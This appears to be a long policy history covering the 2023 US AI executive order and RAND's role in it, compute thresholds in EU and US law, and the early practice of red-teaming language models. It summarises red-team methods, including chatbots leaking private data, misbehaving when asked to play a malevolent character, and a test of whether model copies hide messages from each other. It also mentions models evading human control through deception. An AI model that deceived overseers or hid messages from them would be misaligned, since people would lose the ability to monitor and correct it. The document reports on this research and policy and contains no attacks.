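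Matheny returned to the subject on 22 June, this time giving the number that later appeared in the order. According to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he recommended mandatory reports on clusters, training runs and models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations". He also recommended risk assessments before training very large models, and safety evaluations and red-teaming before releasing them. He told members that many AI companies were calling for government oversight because "it's good for their business".

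Anthropic, one of those companies, summarised its advice to a Commerce Department agency in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, from the same month. It proposed that developers enter large training runs in a confidential government registry before starting them, with details of the model, the computing infrastructure and the safety plan. It also wanted mandatory red-teaming by outsiders before release, once enough qualified outsiders existed, and guidance on how competitors could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

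In July the White House published the first companies' voluntary commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The document described in some detail what red-teamers should look for, including whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, use tools to control physical systems, or copy itself. Companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, partly by limiting access to staff who needed it. That month the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed licences for the highest-risk models. It pointed out that requiring a licence only for release might be too late, because thieves could take a model before then.

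Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) listed six actions for the federal government, four on AI and two on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. He told senators that existing AI models could already help people outside government carry out biological attacks, and that cheaper gene synthesis was also making such attacks easier.

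According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in late October that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and a major White House action due the following week. Biden signed the order on 30 October.

### What section 4.2 required

Much of the order directed agencies to write guidelines and reports. Section 4.2, which cited the Defense Production Act as its authority, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose requirements on private companies that developed "dual-use foundation models" or owned large computing clusters.

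Under the order, a dual-use foundation model was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Examples in the order included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

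Companies developing such a model, or showing that they intended to, had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response.

Officials would have struggled to apply the definition to a model before its training was finished, so the order set interim technical thresholds, which the Commerce Secretary was to replace after consulting other departments. The thresholds covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23, a thousandth as many.

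Cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of their clusters. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with very fast internal connections. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

Section 4.2 required companies to report red-teaming results but did not order them to run the tests. The standards agency NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, but the reports were due to start after 90. Until the guidance existed, companies had to give the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no results to report on that risk. The section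 also did not allow the government to block a model whose results were alarming.

A separate part of section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud computing companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. For this part, the president relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers foreign threats in a declared national emergency. The provisions extended Executive Order 13984, which President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

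### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote in a letter to Matheny that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The table compares the clauses of the testimony and the order, which Cruz cited but did not compare.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
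|---|---|---|
| 1. Require reports on large clusters, adequate cybersecurity, and identity checks on customers doing very large computations | Required reports on clusters (4.2(a)(ii)); called for regulations on foreign cloud customers only (4.2(c)–(d)) | Close on reports, partial on the rest |
| 2. Require developers to protect powerful models from theft, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Required developers to report the protections they had (4.2(a)(i)) | Partial |
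| 3. Require independent assessment before, during and after training, with unsafe models held back | Required reports of red-team results (4.2(a)(i)(C)); ordered NIST guidance on testing (4.1) | Partial on testing, absent on independent review and holding models back |
| 4. Create a safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | No such protection in section 4 | Absent |
| 5. Require gene synthesis companies and equipment makers to check their customers | Ordered a screening framework that included customer checks, and tied federal research funding to it (4.4(b)) | Partial |
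| 6. Require screening of synthesised genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Ordered standards for screening sequences, under the same funding condition and with no set length (4.4(b)) | Partial |

Cruz's claim is roughly right about the subjects the order covers but wrong about the measures it adopts. Section 4 covers five of Alstott's six subjects but adopts none of his recommendations in full. Nearly all the differences arise because Alstott wanted companies to meet requirements, while the order mostly called for them to provide information.

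The order differs most from Alstott's proposal on independent assessment. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the government can refuse permission. Under section 4.2 of the order, a company could send the Commerce Department a worrying test result and release the model the next day. The order postponed the question of whether to require safety evaluations by telling the Department of Homeland Security to include recommendations on it in a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, due within 180 days.

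On gene synthesis, the order relied on the government's power as a funder. Agencies that paid for life-science research were to require researchers to buy from suppliers that followed the screening framework. A company spending its own money could have bought from any supplier.

The order and RAND share the figure of 10^26 but differ on the size of clusters. Alstott's example of a large cluster had more than 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed something like 100,000 of them to reach the order's threshold for clusters. If officials started from RAND's figure, they raised it about tenfold.

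The dates also weaken the case that the testimony was the source of the order. Alstott spoke less than six weeks before Biden signed it. A week before the hearing, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) already described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action". If Alstott was also supplying drafts by then, his testimony may have repeated advice he had already given in private. The match between the testimony and the order would still be evidence of RAND's involvement, though the hearing itself may not have affected the order.

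### The dispute over who wrote it

Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts are taken from Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter, which presents the spokesperson's description as an attempt to play down what Politico reported.

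The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than Cruz suggests. RAND could have sent the White House many pages of text that officials treated as recommendations and then rewrote. The usual rounds of agency comment would probably have changed the text further. The order also required a lot of writing. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team* cites a Brookings finding that it was the longest executive order ever. Outsiders can't tell how much of RAND's wording survived without seeing the drafts.

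RAND's Sella Nevo replied more fully in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Politico's article had identified Matheny and Alstott with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Nevo complained of the article's "conspiratorial tone" and said of advising policymakers, "It is literally what we do."

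Nevo also said that neither he nor the RAND centre he directed had been directly involved in the order or aware of it. This is believable but does little to answer Politico's claims, which were about Alstott and his colleagues. His stronger point was that the companies had promised to protect model weights months before his team published its report on the subject. The promise was public in July, so the White House did not need RAND to suggest protecting weights in October.

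Accounts from White House staff give little detail. Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the White House from Georgetown University on an IPA assignment, told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Released records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary each month, so taxpayers paid it rather than the university's donors. But Buchanan was defending his own conduct, and his statement did not address RAND's drafts.

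### Money and ties to Anthropic

Cruz alleged that RAND had helped write an order that benefited companies it was close to. He pointed to $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on AI risks and called the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies". That description is wrong, because the foundation's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But there was a financial link, since Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

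The $16 million gift was less than 5% of RAND's annual revenue, which ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* put at more than $350 million. It was probably a much larger share of what RAND spent on AI safety, then a small field. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) records a further gift of $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, which he put towards training in technology policy and a research fund. Muehlhauser, who wrote the April 2023 list, recommended that gift. He left Anthropic's board in May 2024, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*.

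Matheny had a more direct tie to Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published the day Alstott testified, named Matheny as one of five initial trustees of a body that would eventually elect most of the company's board. The company described the trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning they did not stand to profit from its success.

Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was still a trustee, but Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He was, however, a trustee in the last weeks before Biden signed the order, when RAND was advising on rules that would apply to Anthropic.

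Neither the funding nor the trusteeship shows that anyone asked RAND for a particular clause. Matheny had proposed mandatory reporting in April, five months before Anthropic announced his appointment. The reporting duties would also have fallen on Anthropic and its largest rivals well before smaller competitors, since Alstott described the threshold of 10^26 operations as several times more than any existing system had used.

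Cruz also made the broader allegation that the order was a plan to control speech. Little in section 4.2 supports this. The tests it lists concern weapons, hacking, and models that act or spread by themselves. The closest support is the order's definition of red-teaming, which includes looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. These were two of the five requests listed in the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). As a member of the minority party, he could ask for documents but could not force RAND to hand them over.

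### Where the main ideas came from

RAND's influence is most plausible where its staff proposed something specific that others had not. The best example is the Defense Production Act, which Matheny suggested using for AI reporting six months before the order. Muehlhauser's list and Anthropic's summary do not mention it. Matheny also proposed reporting on clusters, training runs and models together, as section 4.2 required. But he addressed his April advice to the Department of Defense, and the order gave the job to the Commerce Department.

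The figure of 10^26 is nearly as good a clue. Matheny used it in June and Alstott in September. The companies' July commitments included no number, and Muehlhauser suggested a threshold based on how much computing $1 billion could buy. Still, Matheny and Alstott knew many of the officials and researchers working on the same problem, and any of them could have proposed a round number just above the computing used to train the largest existing models.

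Other parts of section 4.2 match other sources more closely. Its interim list of red-team subjects follows the July commitments almost item by item, including self-replication, which Alstott did not mention. The reports on model weights also correspond to a promise the companies had already made. The foreign customer checks extended Trump's 2021 order, and the gene synthesis provisions directed officials to draw on existing government guidance.

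Several of these proposals were stricter than the order that followed. Muehlhauser and Altman had suggested licences, and Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back unsafe models. Neither proposal reached section 4.2, probably in part because the president could use an existing law to collect information but had no obvious one for licensing AI. The limits of presidential power seem to have shaped the result at least as much as whoever supplied the drafts.

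### Revocation

Agencies had less than fifteen months to carry out the order. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the Commerce Department, including on safety tests. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned from them. The White House science office published the gene synthesis framework that April, and NIST released guidance on managing the risks of generative AI in July.

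The Commerce Department proposed two permanent rules in 2024, one in January on foreign cloud customers and one in September on regular reporting by AI developers and cluster owners. It had finished neither when Biden left office. NIST's guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use models was also still a draft.

In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent, as Cruz noted in his Senate Commerce Committee letter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy.

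The reporting system was easy to end because its regulations were unfinished. A proposed regulation binds nobody, whereas a final one would have stayed in force until the Commerce Department repealed it through a separate process. When Trump signed a new order on frontier models in June 2026, Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way (2026) complained that presidents had repeatedly built up and torn down safeguards "simply by the stroke of a pen". By then, California's legislature had put the 10^26 threshold back into American law through SB 53.

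## Compute thresholds

The 10^26 threshold that California copied from the revoked order refers to the number of multiplications and additions used to train a model. That number depends on the size of the model and the amount of text in its training data. Lawmakers use it because it tends to rise with what a model can do, and because a developer can calculate it before training the model.

### Why compute became the measure

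The case for counting operations starts with scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes and comparing their errors. As developers add compute, along with parameters and data, a model's errors in predicting unseen text fall along a fairly smooth curve.

Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only when training used about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think that jumps like this come from the scoring, because a sum that is almost right gets no credit. The article replies that exact answers often matter in real use. Either way, a developer who trains a much larger model than anyone has before cannot be sure what it will be able to do, so governments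 have good reason to want to be told about it.

Drafters also had practical reasons for using compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can estimate compute before training, that outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets, and that it correlates with cost. They think every other available measure does worse on these points. For instance, capability tests need a finished model, and nobody can count a model's users until after its release.

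Compute thresholds exempt small developers because compute is linked to cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, about a third of the American threshold. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". Few university laboratories could spend that much on one model, so legislators could tell academics and most start-ups that the law would not apply to them.

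### Working out the number

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it has to choose anyway:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six is approximate. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and about four more operations when the training program calculates how to correct it.

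Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26. With 45 trillion tokens, C would be 1.08 × 10^26, above both thresholds. The smaller example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those active parameters. V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put V3 far above the threshold.

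The other method multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they reached and the length of the training run. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act describes both methods. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both figures, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false report.

The same arithmetic explains the cluster test in Executive Order 14110. A cluster running at the test's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Large training runs often reach less than half of the theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% this would take 29 days. In effect, the test covered data centres that could train a reportable model in about a month.

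### The thresholds in each law

| Legal text | Threshold | What it decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Which developers report to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, counting all work to improve the model before release | Which general-purpose models the law presumes to pose systemic risk | In force |
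| Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 | Which models are likely to count as general-purpose at all | In use, not binding |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and over $100 million in training costs; for fine-tuned versions, 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million | Which models the bill would have covered | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, counting later fine-tuning | Which models are frontier models; the heaviest duties need revenue above $500 million | In force |
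| New York RAISE Act, as signed (2025) | 10^26 and over $100 million in compute costs | Which models are frontier models | Amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | 10^26 | Which models are frontier models; large developers have revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The figure of 10^23 appears in the table twice, with different purposes. In the executive order it was a danger threshold for biological models, which can be risky at a scale that would be trivial for a chatbot. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a case from a related field. Researchers set MegaSyn, a drug design tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents.

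The 10^23 threshold in the Commission's guidelines separates general-purpose models from other models and has little to do with danger. The provider of a model above it normally has only the AI Act's basic duties, such as documentation. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). By the formula above, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, so the higher threshold leaves out many small models.

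American lawmakers have changed the financial tests more than the compute figure. Under the RAISE Act as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, a large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The amended version instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, the same test as SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A start-up that spent billions on training frontier models but had no revenue would therefore have been a large developer under the signed text, but would not be one under the amended version.

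Two federal proposals from 2026 also use 10^26. They are the draft Great American AI Act and the July text of Representative Lori Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft Great American AI Act with the state laws. Officials called the number interim in October 2023, but it has since become the usual American threshold for defining a frontier model. The June 2026 executive order is an exception because it relies on classified capability tests.

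### Where the European figure came from

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that included rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. Negotiators then had to decide whether the most capable models should face extra duties and, if so, how to identify them. ORCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks in the Spanish-speaking world, proposed in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* to use a training compute threshold at first and update it periodically.

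Spain took over the Council's rotating presidency that July, so it negotiated on behalf of the member governments. On 7 November news broke that the presidency had circulated a first draft of duties for foundation models, including a "high-impact" category. The next day the offices of Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, sent other members a reaction. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. DailyAI's *Everything you need to know about the EU's landmark agreement on AI* (2023) names Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, and Thierry Breton, the responsible European commissioner, among the leading figures in the final talks.

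Public accounts do not seem to identify who first wrote 10^25 into the text. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission guided this part of the agreement, which also drew on Spanish proposals, some of the Parliament's substance and the Council's structure. Commission staff are therefore the most likely source, followed closely by the Spanish presidency. ORCG's note shows that specialists were suggesting a compute threshold to European lawmakers at about the right time, but not that any official acted on it.

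It is clearer why the figure was chosen than who chose it. Commission officials told journalists a few days later that they had chosen 10^25 to capture the leading models of the day, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Erben and colleagues also think this was probably the intention. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The European threshold was about half that and was meant to regulate some existing models. The American threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's total, because its drafters wanted reports on models that did not exist yet.

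Observers disagreed about how many models that was. Fortune (2023) carried a report that GPT-4 was the only one. Hacker (2023), a law professor, said in a statement published the day after the deal that Google's Gemini and one or two others might also qualify. Epoch AI later estimated 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and about 10^25 for Inflection-2, which fits Hacker's account better. Hacker still considered the threshold too high, because a presumption that covered so few models would leave many capable ones without safety duties.

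The European threshold also triggers much heavier duties, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out. The American order required companies to report tests they had already run. The AI Act requires them to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It might have made more sense to put the lighter duties on the larger group. The AI Act softens this by treating the threshold as a presumption of systemic risk. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and can then argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no such risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for reasons such as its number of users.

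The people who shaped the later technical work are easier to identify. Between September 2024 and June 2025 the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts to help with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. They included Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who wrote the study of thresholds with Alexander Erben and Max Negele. Heim had already published a defence of compute thresholds, and Epoch AI produces the most widely used counts of the models that such thresholds cover. So a small group of specialists supplied much of the theory, the data and the official advice.

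Their influence on the Commission was uneven. The pool commented on the 2025 guidelines, and the annex on measuring compute uses essentially the same two methods as the study. But when the Commission issued the guidelines, it did not raise the EU threshold to 10^26, which was the study's most prominent recommendation.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 operations, plus 22 that it thinks probably used fewer but cannot rule out. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. Only two of those estimates are above 10^26: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI labels speculative. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, and companies have released several generations since, so the counts above 10^25 and 10^26 are both minimums.

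*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. The thresholds would then cover far more than a few exceptional models.

The counts depend heavily on guesswork, because many companies no longer publish enough to use the formula. For some models, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores instead. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which covers nearly the whole gap between the European and American thresholds. A regulator without enough published information would have to rely on what the company told it.

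*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, compute grows tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about a year and a half. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released less than two years after GPT-4, used roughly 22 times as much compute. The American threshold was therefore going to cover ordinary leading models soon unless someone raised it.

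### Where compute and capability come apart

The oldest problem with compute thresholds is that training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Over three years that makes four doublings, or a factor of 16. A capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would then take about 6 × 10^24 in late 2026, below even the European threshold.

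Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch every model that reaches a dangerous level of ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the aim is to watch the few most advanced models, it should rise, because companies have generally used efficiency gains to build more capable systems. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and would use the threshold to identify the top 10 to 20 models. They argue that the 10^25 threshold now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office could not examine them all properly.

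This is a reasonable way to use scarce staff, but a model that was at the frontier two years ago can fall outside the rules without having become any safer. Erben and colleagues answer that society may have adapted by then, for example by using newer AI to defend against older AI. That may be true of some cyberattacks, since companies can patch their software, but it's much less convincing for biological weapons.

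Reasoning at run time is a newer problem. Models such as OpenAI's o1 do better when they have more computing power to work through a question before answering, but this computing doesn't count towards a training threshold. A developer can therefore stay below the threshold by training a smaller model and using more computing power for each answer. Because reasoning at run time also raises test scores, Epoch AI could not estimate o1's training compute from its scores. It thinks that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini, are probably below 10^25. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, which the formula puts at a third of the European threshold.

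Developers can also use techniques that improve a model after the main training run with little extra compute. Many of these improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. SB 53 and the AI Act both count compute used for fine-tuning, but techniques that use so little add little to the total. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could gain abilities typical of one trained with more than 10^26 and still have an official total close to 3 × 10^25.

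Lawmakers also have to decide when a model fine-tuned by a different company counts as a new one. SB 1047 would have treated it as new if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company that modified a systemic-risk model using more than a third of 10^25 operations would have become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office knew of no modification that large. The final guidelines compare the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model, and use the fixed figure only if the company cannot find out the original model's compute.

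Compute is even harder to count when a developer uses distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Commission adds the large model's compute to the small model's, according to Technology's Legal Edge. New York's original text also named distillation, the National Law Review noted. SB 53 lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but not distillation. Even the European rule is hard to apply when a company distils a rival's model through its public interface, because the company may not know how much compute the rival used.

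Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty. The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate training data with other models. Companies have objected that they throw much of this data away and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they keep. Erben and colleagues are sympathetic to such complaints. They warn that each definition encourages developers to choose designs that comply on paper but defeat the purpose of the count, so regulators would have to keep rewriting the definition.

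### The argument over a drifting proxy

Critics conclude that governments have adopted a number that is only a proxy for risk and will keep getting less accurate. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made this case in 2024, questioning whether training compute indicates risk at all and warning that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) responds that Hooker raises real difficulties but misunderstands the role of thresholds in existing laws.

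They describe a compute threshold as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should examine more closely before deciding what to do about them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* agrees, but calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and opposes basing any high-stakes decision, such as whether a company may release a model, on compute alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats compute as an initial measure, and notes that a threshold below the frontier would be the most cautious choice but might burden developers unnecessarily.

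The reply is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure. A filter can be crude if its mistakes are easy to correct, and a company can object if the AI Act wrongly presumes that its model is risky. The reply is weaker for models that the filter misses. The Commission can designate a small but dangerous model only if it knows about the model, and the threshold was supposed to bring dangerous models to its attention. SB 53 has no similar provision for designating models below its threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside California's law regardless of its capabilities.

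The defence of thresholds as filters also depends on someone keeping the number up to date. The EU AI Act describes its figure as "an initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with capability tests. The Commission can change it by delegated act, which is faster than amending the law, though the Parliament or the Council can object. California's Department of Technology will only be able to recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The US Commerce Department had not finished replacing the interim figures in the 2023 executive order when President Trump revoked it.

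The Commission came under pressure to revise the threshold within a month of issuing its guidelines. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Epoch AI estimates that the French model Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would free it from the presumption of systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has no such commercial interest and often calls for stricter safety rules, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. The same change can therefore look like a sensible technical update or a favour to national industry, depending on who asks for it.

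In early 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to the wider criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission keeps to that order, the compute figure will continue to matter more than it was meant to under the Act, because the capability tests meant to supplement it will come later. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, even though tens of models were about to pass the old one.

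ICFG, a European think tank, wants a third tier of duties with a higher compute threshold, so that the Commission would not have to choose one number for every purpose. Another study from the Joint Research Centre's collection suggests counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This would cover small models that spread widely, but only after release.

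The most direct remedy is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule like this would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. The drawback is that developers would find it harder to predict their duties, which would depend on how much compute their largest rival had used, a figure the rival may not have disclosed.

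## Red-teaming

A regulator can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine. To find flaws in those models, governments turned first to red-teaming, which they already knew from defence and computer security.

### From war games to chatbots

By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" when it modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, with a "blue team" representing the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security specialists later adopted the idea, using red teams to study a system as an attacker would and map its weak points. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the 2024 paper that recounts this history, repeats earlier writers' warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. This is a problem for any law that makes red-teaming compulsory.

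When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming unless they came from the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Some laboratories were already doing it. At DeepMind, researchers had one language model write test questions for another, then judged the answers with a program trained to recognise offensive text. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot also leaked private training data and gave out hospital phone numbers as its own.

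OpenAI began using outside red-teamers in 2022, with its image generator DALL-E 2. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, the company gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). That testing lasted six or seven months.

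### One exercise from start to finish

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of an early exercise at Anthropic. The company hired 324 American crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly". The instructions listed sample topics but let the workers choose their own, and the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

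The workers had access only to a chat window connected to one of several models, assigned at random, some with safety measures and some without. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a bad reply and gave Anthropic pairs to use in training. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so they had a reason to hurry. Some reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term that began with a different letter each time. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

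Workers scored their own attacks from 0 to 4 and rated about 35% as successful. Anthropic then had three reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 conversations. Raters often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Reducing the scores to success or failure raised it to 0.49.

To fix the problems, Anthropic used the pairs of replies to train a model that scored harmfulness. One safety measure generated 16 replies and kept the two least harmful. It was the hardest to defeat, but often because it dodged the question. Another used the scores to retrain the chatbot, and larger retrained models resisted attack better than smaller ones. A simpler measure, showing the model examples of good behaviour, made little difference against human attackers, although Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions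 had suggested that it worked well.

Anthropic released the attacks for others to study and described the gaps in the data. Nobody had asked the models for malicious code, although their training data included some code. Staff had found that the chatbot would misbehave if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the published data did not include those attacks. The company also doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

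OpenAI's method deals with that last problem by using experts, but leaves open which version they should test. Experts who test an early version without safeguards learn more about what the model can do, but their results may be out of date by the time the model is released. Ahmad and colleagues also describe turning red-teamers' discoveries into repeatable tests. For example, when red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, OpenAI built tests of whether one copy of a model could hide a message for another to read.

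### How officials took it up

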